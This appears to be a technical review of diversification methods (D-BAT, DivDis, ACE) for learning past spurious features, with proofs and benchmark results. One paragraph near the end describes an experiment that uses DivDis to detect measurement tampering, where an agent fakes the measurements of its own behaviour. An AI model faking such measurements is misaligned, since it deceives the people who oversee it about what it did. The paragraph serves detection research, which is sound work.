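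Even that gain is hard to interpret, because they found $\alpha=10^{-6}$ to be best on Camelyon17. At this weight, an image on which both models give 99.9% to the same label adds only about six millionths to the loss. The term may still have had an effect, since the source loss also comes close to zero once a network fits its training data. They explain the small weight by saying that when the first model already does well on the new hospital, strong disagreement would force the second model into mistakes. But it is hard to say that the two models learned different features on this dataset, as the models trained on coloured digits did.

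The chest X-rays with and without drains are a more direct test because the suspected spurious feature, the drain, is identified. Lee and colleagues measured the AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random image with a collapsed lung above a random image without one. For patients without a drain, it rose from 0.717 with ERM to 0.737 with DivDis, while pseudo-labelling gave 0.721. For patients with a drain, it barely changed, from 0.904 with ERM to 0.902 with DivDis. DivDis therefore closed only about a tenth of the gap between the two groups. Lee and colleagues also selected the unlabelled images so that drain and no-drain cases were equally common. A hospital could do the same only if someone had already recorded which images contain drains.

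### Disagreement as a measure of uncertainty

Pagliardini and colleagues also used D-BAT to estimate uncertainty, which doesn't require choosing a model. When two models disagree on an unfamiliar input, their averaged prediction is close to 50–50, so the ensemble's output can indicate that the prediction is uncertain.

In one experiment they trained pairs of small networks to tell the digit zero from the digit one, with the digits two to nine as unlabelled data. They then mixed an image of a zero and an image of a one in proportions $(1-t)$ and $t$, with $t$ running from −1 to 2, and measured the entropy of the ensemble's prediction, which is highest when both labels are equally likely. Real digits lie at $t=0$ and $t=1$. Ordinary ensembles were uncertain only near the boundary between the two digits and were confident on the distorted images outside the range from $t=0$ to $t=1$. D-BAT ensembles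 were uncertain on those distorted images too, although their uncertainty varied considerably from run to run. Both kinds of ensemble had a test accuracy of about 99%.

A harder test trained four networks on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, used the other five as unlabelled data, and measured the ensemble's confidence on images of other objects from CIFAR-100. Ordinary ensembles and MC-Dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off, gave many of these images a top probability above 0.9, while most D-BAT predictions stayed below 0.7. On the five training classes, the D-BAT ensemble was 91.2% accurate, compared with 92% for the ordinary ensemble and 90.4% for MC-Dropout. The unlabelled images came from the same photo collection as the training images, and the experiment doesn't show how well D-BAT's lower confidence carries over to inputs that resemble neither.

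## Why the make-up of the target data decides which method works

On the four-quadrant task, DivDis finds the correct left–right rule when the target points fill the whole square, and D-BAT finds it when they fill only the two ambiguous quadrants. The mix rate, which is the share of conflicting examples, is 0.5 for the whole square and 1 for the two quadrants. Each loss reaches its minimum at the correct rule for only one mix rate, but neither loss has a setting for it.

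### The mix rate that each loss assumes

Daniels and colleagues prove this for two heads and two features. In the correct pair of heads, one follows the core feature exactly and the other follows the spurious feature. They call a loss proper if no other pair scores lower than the correct one. The source loss of ERM is proper, but it cannot lead training to the correct pair because every pair that fits the source labels minimises it. With an improper loss, better optimisation can move the heads away from the correct pair.

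For DivDis, the proof covers only the mutual-information term. This term is never negative and is zero only for independent heads, so the correct pair reaches the minimum only if the core and the spurious feature are independent in the target data. Let $a$ be the share of target examples whose core feature points to the positive label, and $b$ the same share for the spurious feature. Under independence, the core feature alone is positive on a share $a(1-b)$ of the examples, and the spurious feature alone on a share $(1-a)b$. Their sum is the mix rate at which DivDis is proper:

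$$r^*=a(1-b)+(1-a)b.$$

Conversely, a mix rate of $r^*$ implies independence, because $a$, $b$ and the mix rate together determine how often each of the four combinations occurs.

The D-BAT term is zero only if the two heads disagree with certainty on every target example. The correct pair of heads does this only at $r=1$, when the two features conflict on all of them.

Now suppose that both features are balanced and that conflicts are equally common in both directions. Each of the two matching combinations then has a share of $(1-r)/2$, and each of the two conflicting ones has a share of $r/2$. The mutual information of the correct pair is

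$$\log 2-H(r),\qquad H(r)=-r\log r-(1-r)\log(1-r).$$

D-BAT's disagreement loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that its two heads give different labels. If each head gives its answer a probability of 99%, the probability of different labels on an example where the features agree is $2\times0.99\times0.01=0.0198$, so the loss is 3.92. On an example where the features conflict, the probability is $0.99^2+0.01^2=0.9802$, and the loss is 0.02.

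| Mix rate | Mutual information of the correct pair | Average D-BAT term of the correct pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 3.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 2.95 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.97 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.02 |

If the second head gives each label a probability of one half, the D-BAT term is 0.69 on every example. The correct pair scores worse than this unless the mix rate is above about 0.83.

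The source loss limits the damage, because a head that classifies waterbirds on water correctly in the source data will usually do so in the target data too. For D-BAT, one can calculate how far this protection goes. Suppose the first model follows the background with certainty, and the second can choose one probability for each matching group. It then gives the correct label a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha(1-r)},$$

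so it keeps the source labels only while $\alpha<1/(1-r)$. The limit falls from 2 on the four-quadrant data to about 1.1 at a mix rate of 0.1. Marchant and colleagues rewrite the objective so that one can optimise it separately at each input. For a simple count of errors and disagreements, this form implies that the best second model contradicts the first wherever $\alpha$ times the target density exceeds the source density, even where the source labels show that the first model is right. Daniels and colleagues accordingly expect the best weight for D-BAT to depend on the mix rate and usually to be below one. A user who doesn't know the mix rate cannot work out the weight in advance.

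DivDis behaves differently below and above its independence point. In the balanced case with $r=0.1$, two heads that label every matching example correctly cannot reduce their mutual information below 0.37. The correct pair is still the best one that fits the matching examples, and a moderate weight on the target term can preserve it. At $r=1$, two heads can label all source data correctly and still reach zero mutual information by agreeing on half of the conflicting examples, as the diagonal rule does in the four-quadrant task. This adds no source loss, so no weight on the target term makes the correct pair preferable.

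### Unbalanced classes

If either feature is balanced in the target data, $r^*$ is 0.5 whatever the share of the other. In the Waterbirds validation and test sets, half of each bird type appears on land, so background is balanced and independent of bird type. DivDis used the validation images as target data, so it got its 82.4% on Waterbirds-CC under the condition that its loss assumes. This result is little evidence of how well DivDis would work on a target set where bird and background conflict in only one image in ten.

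In the other two datasets, the independence point depends on the mix rate. Daniels and colleagues varied the mix rate while keeping the ratio between the two minority groups fixed, which also changed the shares $a$ and $b$.

| Mix rate | Independence point in CelebA-CC | Independence point in MultiNLI-CC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
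| 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

At a mix rate of 1, the CelebA target data are 98% dark-haired women and 2% blond men. Hair colour and gender always conflict, but both are nearly constant, so their mutual information is only about 0.10, compared with 0.69 in the balanced case. DivDis is therefore close to proper on CelebA at high mix rates and far from proper at a mix rate of 0.1. The common claim that DivDis needs a mix rate of 0.5 holds only when at least one feature is balanced.

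The label-frequency term, which the proof leaves out, adds the assumption that the target's label shares are close to the expected ones. In the complete-correlation version of Waterbirds, about 23% of the source images and 21% of the target images show waterbirds. If a user takes the source share as the expected share, the term is almost zero on the target images for a perfect bird head and about 0.17 for a perfect background head, which predicts "water" half the time. The term favours the bird head in this dataset only because the share of waterbirds changed less between source and target than the share of water backgrounds.

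### Experiments that vary the unlabelled data

Benoit and colleagues studied the same dependence before Daniels and colleagues gave their proofs. They describe the target data by a "spurious ratio", the share of examples on which the spurious feature gives the right label. The figures below are converted to mix rates, which equal one minus the spurious ratio.

Their first proposition concerns the four-quadrant task with straight boundaries through the centre and the first hypothesis fixed at the top–bottom rule. To compare only the losses, they wrote DivDis-Seq, a version of DivDis that trains its hypotheses one after another, as D-BAT does. At a mix rate of 1, D-BAT again finds the correct rule and DivDis-Seq finds the diagonal. At 0.5, DivDis-Seq finds the correct rule, while D-BAT finds the top–bottom rule with its answers reversed, which gets every source label wrong.

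Between these two values, the DivDis-Seq boundary lies at an angle of

$$90^\circ-\arctan\frac{2r-1}{r}$$

to the horizontal. The correct boundary is vertical, at 90°. At a mix rate of 0.75, the formula gives 56°, so the boundary is already 34° off.

According to the proof for D-BAT, the method learns the reversed rule at any of these mix rates below 1, whatever $\alpha$ is. The proof assumes both hypotheses are completely certain, which makes the loss infinite if they agree on even one target example. With probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, the loss is finite and $\alpha$ matters, as the limit $1/(1-r)$ shows. In simulations with 500 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled points, the D-BAT boundary turned gradually from the correct rule to the reversed one as the mix rate fell. Replacing the straight boundaries with a small neural network gave the same overall pattern.

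Benoit and colleagues then trained a small image network on digits stacked with vehicles and on digits stacked with clothing. Digit and object were perfectly correlated in the source data, and the experiments varied the mix rate, which is the proportion of unlabelled images where the two conflicted. D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 1, and both versions of DivDis did best at 0.5. Away from these values, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. As the mix rate approached zero, the accuracy of all the methods fell to chance.

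These experiments used large weights on the disagreement term, 5 for D-BAT and 50 for DivDis, whereas Pagliardini and colleagues never went above 1 for D-BAT. Such weights could exaggerate the effect, so Benoit and colleagues repeated the digit-and-vehicle experiment with other weights and used labelled validation images to choose the best one for each mix rate. The pattern stayed the same. Because this tuning used labels that a user would not normally have, the result is good evidence that tuning alone doesn't solve the problem.

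The effect was much smaller on CelebA-CC, with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious feature:

| Method | Mix rate 1 | Mix rate 0.5 | Mix rate 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6% | 82.8% | 74.6% |
| DivDis-Seq | 84.8% | 86.1% | 73.2% |

Each method performs best at the mix rate the theory predicts, but its accuracy drops by less than two points at the other method's best mix rate. DivDis-Seq matches D-BAT at a mix rate of 1. These are average accuracies, which can hide larger losses in one group. The unbalanced classes may also have helped DivDis-Seq, if the target data had proportions like those of Daniels and colleagues, where the independence point is close to 1 at this mix rate.

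### Architecture and pretraining

Even with a suitable mix rate, disagreement may not lead to the core feature. A flexible network can fit the source data and still label $N$ target images in any of $2^N$ ways. Benoit and colleagues prove in their second proposition that there can be $2N-1$ hypotheses, any two of which agree on at most half of the images and none of which is more than 50% accurate.

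The construction comes from coding theory. For four images whose correct labels are all 0, the seven labellings 0101, 0011, 0110, 1010, 1100, 1001 and 1111 differ from one another on at least two images, and each is wrong on at least two. For larger sets, the Hadamard code gives $2N$ such labellings. The proof flips the labels of the same images in all of them so that one matches the correct labelling, then removes that one. Flipping doesn't change the number of images on which any two labellings differ. The result extends to more than two classes when the number of classes is prime.

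This shows that such a collection exists, but training may not find it. A network's architecture and pretraining determine which labellings it learns easily, so Benoit and colleagues compared ten combinations of the two, seven of which are shown in the table. All the pretrained networks had learned from ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs, some using its labels and others using self-supervised training, which needs none. ViT stands for vision transformer, an alternative to the convolutional ResNet. Office-Home figures are average accuracies, Waterbirds-CC figures are worst-group accuracies, and the DivDis columns give the better of two heads.

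| Network and pretraining | Office-Home: ERM | D-BAT | DivDis | Waterbirds-CC: ERM | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 (self-supervised) | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially robust | 53.6% | 55.5% | 51.4% | 20.9% | 49.7% | 47.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
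| ViT, MAE (self-supervised) | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |
| ViT, DINO (self-supervised) | 55.5% | 61.6% | 10.3% | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% |
| ViT, ImageNet labels | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |

D-BAT loses 17 points on Office-Home and 11 on Waterbirds-CC when the second-best network replaces the best one. DivDis loses 15 and 21 points. The vision transformer trained with ImageNet labels is best on Office-Home, but with DivDis it gets only 22.7% on Waterbirds-CC, less than with ERM. ImageNet accuracy does not reliably identify the best network either, since the MAE network had the highest ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning but was not the best choice for either method on either dataset.

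On Office-Home, the choice of network matters far more than the disagreement term. Replacing a ResNet-50 trained with ImageNet labels with a vision transformer trained the same way raises ERM by nearly 18 points, while D-BAT adds about three points to the transformer and none to the ResNet-50. DivDis scores below ERM for six of the seven networks in the table. On Waterbirds-CC, the disagreement term has a large effect with most pretrained networks. For example, D-BAT more than doubles the worst-group accuracy of the same ResNet-50.

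The theory also doesn't predict which method wins on Waterbirds-CC. Bird and background are independent in the unlabelled images, which should favour DivDis, but D-BAT scored higher with six of the ten networks. Three of those six leads are within the variation between runs. D-BAT may have done better because it trains separate networks, while the DivDis heads share one set of features, but the experiment was not designed to test this.

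### More hypotheses

If two hypotheses miss the core feature, a third or fourth might find it. Benoit and colleagues tested this with the second-best network for each method and dataset:

| Dataset and method | 2 hypotheses | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT (newest hypothesis) | 57.1% | 45.0% | 45.5% | 44.5% |
| Waterbirds-CC, DivDis (best head) | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% |
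| Office-Home, D-BAT (newest hypothesis) | 61.9% | 62.6% | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| Office-Home, DivDis (best head) | 55.9% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% |

Adding hypotheses never brought a gain large enough to matter or closed the gap to the best network. When they trained DivDis with up to 64 heads on Waterbirds-CC, even the best head got worse as the number of heads grew. Their preliminary explanation is that the loss averages over all pairs of heads, and training no longer minimises this average well with more than about eight heads. They suggest that penalising the most similar pair might work better.

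DivDis did better with four heads than with two on the collages of Teney and colleagues, which have four predictive features, whereas Waterbirds has two obvious ones. More heads seem to help when the data has more distinct features to find, but they do not make up for a network's trouble learning the core feature.

### The mix rate depends on what the first model learned

An image may contain several spurious features, and each conflicts with the core feature at its own rate. For D-BAT, only the rate for the feature that the first model uses matters. The best network therefore depends on the unlabelled data, as Benoit and colleagues showed with a constructed example.

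One experiment divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two sets of five and took this division as the correct labelling. It also used two artificial labellings from earlier work, one that a simple fully connected network learns especially easily and one that suits a ResNet-18. The source data contained only the images on which all three labellings agreed, about 12,000 in total. With ERM, each network should therefore learn the artificial labelling that suits it. The experiment also used two unlabelled sets of about 24,000 images. In each set, the correct labelling conflicted with one artificial labelling on every image and with the other on half of the images.

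| Artificial labelling that always conflicts with the correct one | D-BAT with the fully connected network | D-BAT with ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The one suited to the fully connected network | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The one suited to ResNet-18 | 55.4% | 77.0% |

Each network succeeds when its preferred labelling has a mix rate of 1 and falls close to chance when that rate is 0.5. When a vision transformer replaced the fully connected network, the better network again depended on the unlabelled set, but the transformer still got 68.1% on the set that suited the ResNet. Benoit and colleagues tested only D-BAT in this way, and real data will rarely be arranged so unfavourably. Still, a network that works with one unlabelled set may not work with another.

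A result on ordinary Waterbirds also shows how much D-BAT depends on its first model. When Daniels and colleagues gave both D-BAT models the bird labels, average accuracy on birds was 60.2%, with a spread of 19 points between runs. When they trained one model on background labels instead, it rose to 89.6%. They think this is probably because the background model learned a cleaner version of the background, so disagreeing with it pointed more clearly to the bird. However, someone who has background labels already knows the spurious feature and can use simpler corrections.

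### Disagreement through irrelevant features

Both losses depend only on the heads' predictions, so the heads can satisfy them by disagreeing for reasons unrelated to the intended label. Daniels and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of their own method too.

Suppose that all source photographs of birds were taken on sunny days and half of the target photographs on cloudy ones, and that the weather is unrelated to the background. One head predicts from the background. The other does the same on sunny days but reverses its answer on cloudy ones. Both fit the source labels perfectly. On balanced target data they agree on half of the images and their mutual information is zero, as for the correct pair at a mix rate of 0.5, although neither head has learned anything about birds. This resembles the shortcut that Pagliardini and colleagues describe for D-BAT, and it shows that DivDis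 is vulnerable to the same problem.

Such a rule is more complicated than following the background alone, and it may or may not be easier for a network to learn than following the bird. Benoit and colleagues used an agreement score to investigate what kind of rules the heads learn. They trained two new networks on the labels a hypothesis gives, using different random starting weights, and measured how often the two networks agreed on unseen images. A high score means the labels follow a pattern that this kind of network learns easily.

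On a CIFAR-10 task with a complete source correlation and a mix rate of 0.5, the correct labelling scored 0.83, and labellings that were random outside the source data scored 0.63. The hypotheses from D-BAT and DivDis scored 0.82 and 0.81, but their accuracy was only 60.1% and 57.3%. The heads had therefore learned consistent patterns that were mostly not the intended one. DivDis should do best at this mix rate, so the mix rate cannot explain its failure.

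On Waterbirds, they ran the same test with and without pretraining on ImageNet:

| Hypothesis | Agreement score | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.84 | 100% |
| D-BAT, no pretraining | 0.89 | 25.3% |
| D-BAT, pretrained | 0.86 | 59.1% |
| DivDis, no pretraining | 0.91 | 28.9% |
| DivDis, pretrained | 0.86 | 81.3% |

Without pretraining, the heads learned patterns that were easier for the network to learn than the difference between the birds. Pretraining hardly changed the agreement scores but greatly improved accuracy, presumably because some of the pretrained features already described birds. The agreement score does not identify which patterns the heads learned. They could be unrelated features or blends of bird and background.

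Heads can also disagree on images that belong to none of the classes. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) uses this to detect outliers in semi-supervised learning, where a small labelled set comes with many unlabelled images, some of them outliers. The method trains heads to be statistically independent on the unlabelled images, on the assumption that they will disagree on the outliers, and scores each image by how similar the heads' predictions are. But if the goal is to classify birds and the target set is full of irrelevant photographs, much of the disagreement could be on those photographs rather than on the birds.

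### Tests with larger pretrained models

*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* reports a test on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes. Each ensemble had five members that shared a frozen vision transformer and differed only in their last two layers. DivDis and D-BAT used unlabelled images from ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. On mildly corrupted photographs, the five members gave an average of 1.04 different answers per image with either method, compared with 1.09 for ordinary networks trained from different random seeds and 1.11 for networks with different training settings. The disagreement terms therefore produced almost no disagreement on these images. On photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes, D-BAT members averaged 1.91 different answers, compared with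 1.33 for networks with different training settings, which fits the concern about outliers.

The disagreement losses did not improve the best ensemble member either. On ImageNet-R, a single network got 44.7%, the best member with varied training settings 45.4%, the best D-BAT member 44.3% and the best DivDis member 40.8%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to D-BAT because its members trained simultaneously, which Pagliardini and colleagues advise against. ImageNet also has no known feature that matches the labels completely, so the mix rate is not clearly defined there. The experiment shows that these losses are not a general way to improve a large pretrained classifier, but it is weaker evidence about their value when a strong spurious feature is present.

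Daniels and colleagues tested whether DivDis could detect measurement tampering, using two small language models, CodeGen-350M and Pythia-1B. In the trusted source data, measurements of an agent's behaviour are always accurate, so good outcomes and good measurements coincide. In the target data, the agent may have faked the measurements, and about 10% of cases are false positives of this kind. DivDis separated real from fake successes better than two simple baselines on both datasets, but less well than a probe that looks for inconsistencies between measurements, information that DivDis did not use. The target cases are consistently harder than the source cases, and Daniels and colleagues warn that this may lead heads to disagree even where outcome and measurement match.

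## Disagreeing only where the hypotheses already differ

D-BAT's loss is lowest when two heads disagree on every target image, and DivDis's loss is lowest when the heads' answers are independent, so each method suits only one mix rate. ACE, which Daniels and colleagues propose, picks out the minority of target images on which the heads are most likely to disagree. It gives the heads conflicting pseudo-labels for these images and trains on them as if they were real labels. The user supplies a lower bound on the mix rate, which sets how many images to pick.

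### The algorithm

Two heads on a shared network receive a batch of labelled source images and a batch of $N$ unlabelled target images. On the source images both heads have the usual cross-entropy loss. With two possible labels, 0 and 1, the heads can disagree in two ways: head 1 answers 0 and head 2 answers 1, written $(0,1)$, or the reverse, written $(1,0)$. Let $p_1^0(x)$ be the probability that head 1 gives to label 0 on image $x$, and so on. For each target batch, ACE does the following:

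1. It scores every image for each pattern. The score for $(0,1)$ is $p_1^0(x)\,p_2^1(x)$, and the score for $(1,0)$ is $p_1^1(x)\,p_2^0(x)$.
2. For each pattern it takes the $k$ images with the highest scores, where $k=\lfloor N\bar r\rfloor$ and $\bar r$ is the lower bound on the share of target images with that pattern.
3. It gives the selected images the pseudo-labels of their pattern. An image selected for $(0,1)$ gets the label 0 for head 1 and the label 1 for head 2.
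4. It takes a training step on the source labels and the pseudo-labels together, and starts again with the next batch.

If $m_i^{(0,1)}$ is 1 for an image selected for $(0,1)$ and 0 for any other, and likewise for $(1,0)$, the target loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACE}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[-m_i^{(0,1)}\log\big(p_1^0(x_i)\,p_2^1(x_i)\big)-m_i^{(1,0)}\log\big(p_1^1(x_i)\,p_2^0(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

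The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so each selected image contributes two cross-entropy losses, one per head. Daniels and colleagues use this form in their proof. For validation they instead average the loss within each pattern, which keeps its size comparable when $k$ changes. The full objective adds the target loss to the source loss with a weight that they set between 1 and 8, depending on the dataset.

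ACE is a kind of self-training. Self-training normally uses a model's most likely answer as the pseudo-label, but ACE uses the most likely pair of conflicting answers, which can contradict what a head currently predicts. The method extends to more heads, though the number of ways they can disagree grows quickly and is already six for three heads with two labels. All the experiments used two heads.

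### One batch by hand

Take a batch of ten target images early in training. Label 1 is "waterbird" and label 0 is "landbird". The probabilities below are invented.

| Image | Bird and background | Head 1: waterbird | Head 2: waterbird | Score for (0,1) | Score for (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Landbird on land | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 | Landbird on land | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
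| 3 | Landbird on land | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 4 | Waterbird on water | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 5 | Waterbird on water | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 6 | Waterbird on water, blurred | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 7 | Landbird on water | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 8 | Landbird on water | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 9 | Waterbird on land | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 10 | Waterbird on land | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

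Both heads still classify by the background. Each gives "waterbird" a probability above 50% on exactly the images with water, so their predictions agree on all ten. Head 1 just has lower confidence when the bird and background conflict.

Suppose the lower bound is 0.1 for each pattern, so $k=1$. ACE selects image 7 for $(0,1)$ and image 9 for $(1,0)$. For image 7, head 1 gets the pseudo-label "landbird", to which it gives a probability of 0.40, and head 2 gets "waterbird", to which it gives 0.80. The loss is $-\log 0.40-\log 0.80=0.92+0.22=1.14$, and it is the same for image 9. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to a head's raw output, before conversion to a probability, has a magnitude of one minus the probability of the target label. This is 0.60 for head 1 and 0.20 for head 2, so head 1's gradient is three times as large. Training moves head 1 towards the correct labels, "landbird"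 on image 7 and "waterbird" on image 9, and makes head 2 more confident in predicting from the background, so a small initial difference between the heads grows into two different rules.

The mix rate in this batch is 0.4, so a bound of 0.2 for each pattern would also hold. But with $k=2$, ACE would select image 6 for $(0,1)$ ahead of image 8, and head 1 would learn to classify a blurred waterbird as a landbird. A few steps with $k=1$ would probably raise the score of image 8 above that of image 6, because head 1 would be getting better at classifying landbirds on water. Daniels and colleagues therefore use a schedule that starts the bound at zero and raises it by the same amount with each pass through the data.

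Now suppose training has succeeded, so head 1 follows the bird and head 2 follows the background, each with 99% confidence. At $k=2$, every selected image has a conflicting bird and background, and its loss is only 0.02. At $k=3$, which assumes a mix rate of 0.6, the third image selected for each pattern must be one whose bird and background match. Its score is at best $0.99\times0.01$, for a loss of 4.62. Training can reduce that loss only by making one head misclassify an image it had classified correctly.

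The scores also have a weakness at the start of training. If the two heads are identical, both scores equal $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p=0.5$. ACE then selects the images the heads are least certain about, whether or not the core and spurious features conflict, and it selects the same images for both patterns.

### Whether the boundaries fall in gaps between clusters

Daniels and colleagues claim that ACE has three advantages: it places decision boundaries in regions with little data, its joint training is stable, and the true features minimise its loss whenever the bound holds.

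The claim about boundaries comes from self-training. If examples form clusters, and all members of a cluster share a label, the correct boundary runs through the gaps between clusters. Pseudo-labels push a head towards certainty on the selected images, and a boundary that passes through a cluster leaves the head uncertain about many of its members. Mutual information does not push heads towards certainty, since it is zero for two heads that give each label a probability of one half. In ACE the same two heads have a loss of $2\log 2$, or 1.39, on every selected image. D-BAT's loss does favour certainty, but when one head gives each label a probability of one half, changing the other head does not alter the loss.

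The experiments provide little evidence about where the boundaries actually fall. For their toy task, Daniels and colleagues replaced Lee and colleagues' four evenly filled quadrants with four tight clusters with a standard deviation of 0.01, which they say better resemble features separated by regions of low density. The toy data therefore satisfy the assumption by design, so success on them can't test it. The images that combine digits with vehicles or clothing are also favourable, since a zero and a one have few intermediate forms. Hair colour is less clearly separated, and ACE does well there too, but that result could come from the selection of images rather than from the confident labels. A version of ACE with soft targets would help separate the two explanations, but Daniels and colleagues leave it to future work.

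### Whether joint training is stable

ACE trains both heads together on one shared network, whereas D-BAT works best when its models train one after the other. Training the heads together takes less compute, and neither head's training has to be delayed until the other has settled on a feature.

The best evidence for stability comes from ordinary Waterbirds, where the worst-group accuracy of ACE with a bound of 0.5 varied by 2.3 points between runs, compared with 8.1 for DivDis and 23.4 for D-BAT. With a bound of 0.1, though, it varied by 12.8 points, more than DivDis. Stability seems to depend at least as much on a well-chosen bound as on the form of the loss. The D-BAT models were also trained one after the other, so the experiment does not compare ACE and D-BAT when both are trained jointly.

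The weight on the target loss is a second indication. Across the six datasets, the best weights ranged from 1 to 8 for ACE, from 1 to 64 for DivDis, and from 0.01 to 0.3 for D-BAT. ACE's range is the narrowest in relative terms, so a user who guesses the weight for a new dataset is likely to be closer to the best value with ACE.

Removing the schedule made ACE substantially worse at low mix rates with a bound of 0.5, but made only a modest difference with a bound of 0.1. This is expected, since a bound of 0.5 forces many wrong pseudo-labels when few images conflict.

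### Whether the true features minimise the loss

Daniels and colleagues prove that ACE's target loss is proper if and only if the bound for each pattern is no higher than that pattern's true share. The proof treats the whole target set as a single batch. If the bounds hold, the set contains at least $k$ images of each pattern. For each pattern, the correct pair gives images that have it a score of 1 and all others a score of 0, so ACE selects only images with the pattern, and the loss is zero. If a bound is too high, some selected image must lack the pattern, and the correct pair incurs a loss on it.

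This requirement is weaker than those of DivDis and D-BAT, because a range of mix rates satisfies it. But a proper loss may not be useful. A bound of zero is always safe, but it turns ACE into ERM. A positive bound can also be too low. Suppose the true mix rate is 0.5 and the bound is 0.1. Head 1 follows the bird. Head 2 follows the background on a fifth of the conflicting images, enough to fill the quota for each pattern, and the bird on the rest. This pair has zero loss, although head 2 has learned a mixture of bird and background. Raising the bound to 0.5 rules out this mixture but leaves no margin for error. The user has to balance these two risks, and the theorem does not give the best bound.

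Training uses small batches whose composition varies. Daniels and colleagues used 64 target images per batch. With one bound of 0.1 for both patterns together, $k$ is 6. If the true mix rate is exactly 0.1, about 37% of random batches contain fewer than six conflicting images. In those batches, at least one pseudo-label is wrong even for the correct pair. At a true mix rate of 0.25, this happens in fewer than one batch in a thousand. The bound should therefore be somewhat below the true rate, even though a bound equal to the true rate holds for the whole target set.

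The condition also applies to each pattern separately, which is a problem when most conflicts follow the same pattern. At a mix rate of 0.5 in CelebA, blond men make up only 1% of the target data. A bound of 0.5 split evenly between the two patterns requires 25% for each, and even a bound of 0.1 requires 5%. Daniels and colleagues therefore applied a single bound to both patterns combined for Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, and kept separate bounds for the three balanced datasets. Each version did better on the kind of data they used it for, and the choice had a significant effect. So a user of ACE needs some idea of the class balance in the target data as well as the mix rate. The label-frequency term in DivDis requires similar knowledge.

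### Six datasets at different mix rates

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE with DivDis, D-BAT and ERM on six datasets with complete correlations: the toy clusters, digits stacked with clothing, digits stacked with vehicles, and versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. They varied the mix rate from 0.1 to 1.0 and ran each setting with three random seeds. They used a ResNet-50 for image tasks and BERT for text tasks. ACE 0.1 and ACE 0.5 denote ACE with lower bounds of 0.1 and 0.5.

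Across all six datasets taken together, ACE did better than the older methods when its bound held and was fairly tight, which was the case for ACE 0.1 at the lowest mix rates and ACE 0.5 at mix rates of 0.5 and above. Outside these conditions, ACE had no general lead. The bound of ACE 0.5 is false at mix rates of 0.1 and 0.25. The bound of ACE 0.1 is true at 0.75 and 1.0 but too loose to exclude many wrong pairs, and D-BAT's loss is also proper at 1.0. The results for DivDis and D-BAT varied with the mix rate much as the theory predicts, consistent with what Benoit and colleagues had found on other versions of the stacked digits.

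In worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, by contrast, ACE 0.5 roughly matched or beat every other method, including ACE 0.1, over the whole range of mix rates. The theory doesn't predict this, since a bound of 0.5 is false when the mix rate is low. One plausible explanation is the schedule, which raises the bound from zero during training. Except on the toy task, Daniels and colleagues kept the version of the network with the best validation loss. At low mix rates, that version may come from early in training, before the bound had risen past the true rate.

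Three features of the comparison favour ACE, and they make the size of its lead uncertain:

- The main score counts accuracy on both the core and the spurious feature, because Daniels and colleagues regard both as valid generalisations of the source labels. Someone who only wants to classify birds doesn't need an accurate background head. On Waterbirds and CelebA, DivDis learned the core feature better than the spurious one, so the combined score understates its use to that person.
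- They tuned the weights at each dataset's default mix rate, usually close to 0.5, and used them at every other rate. Their early experiments showed little variation in the best settings. But a fixed weight probably handicaps D-BAT, whose best weight should depend on the mix rate.
- Each D-BAT model trained for half the total number of epochs with half the batch size, to keep the cost similar. The rule they used to choose settings without target labels also suits ACE better than it suits the other methods.

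ACE is meant to correct a real weakness, since D-BAT and DivDis depended on the mix rate even when Benoit and colleagues tuned the weights for each rate. But the comparison may exaggerate how much ACE gains from correcting it.

### Waterbirds with minority groups in training

Because a user may not know whether a correlation is complete, Daniels and colleagues also ran the methods on ordinary Waterbirds. They gave both heads the bird labels and turned off the schedule. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with the spread between runs.

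| Method | Birds, average | Background, average | Birds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.7 ± 1.1 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 72.9 ± 1.3 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| ACE 0.1 | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 74.0 ± 3.6 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
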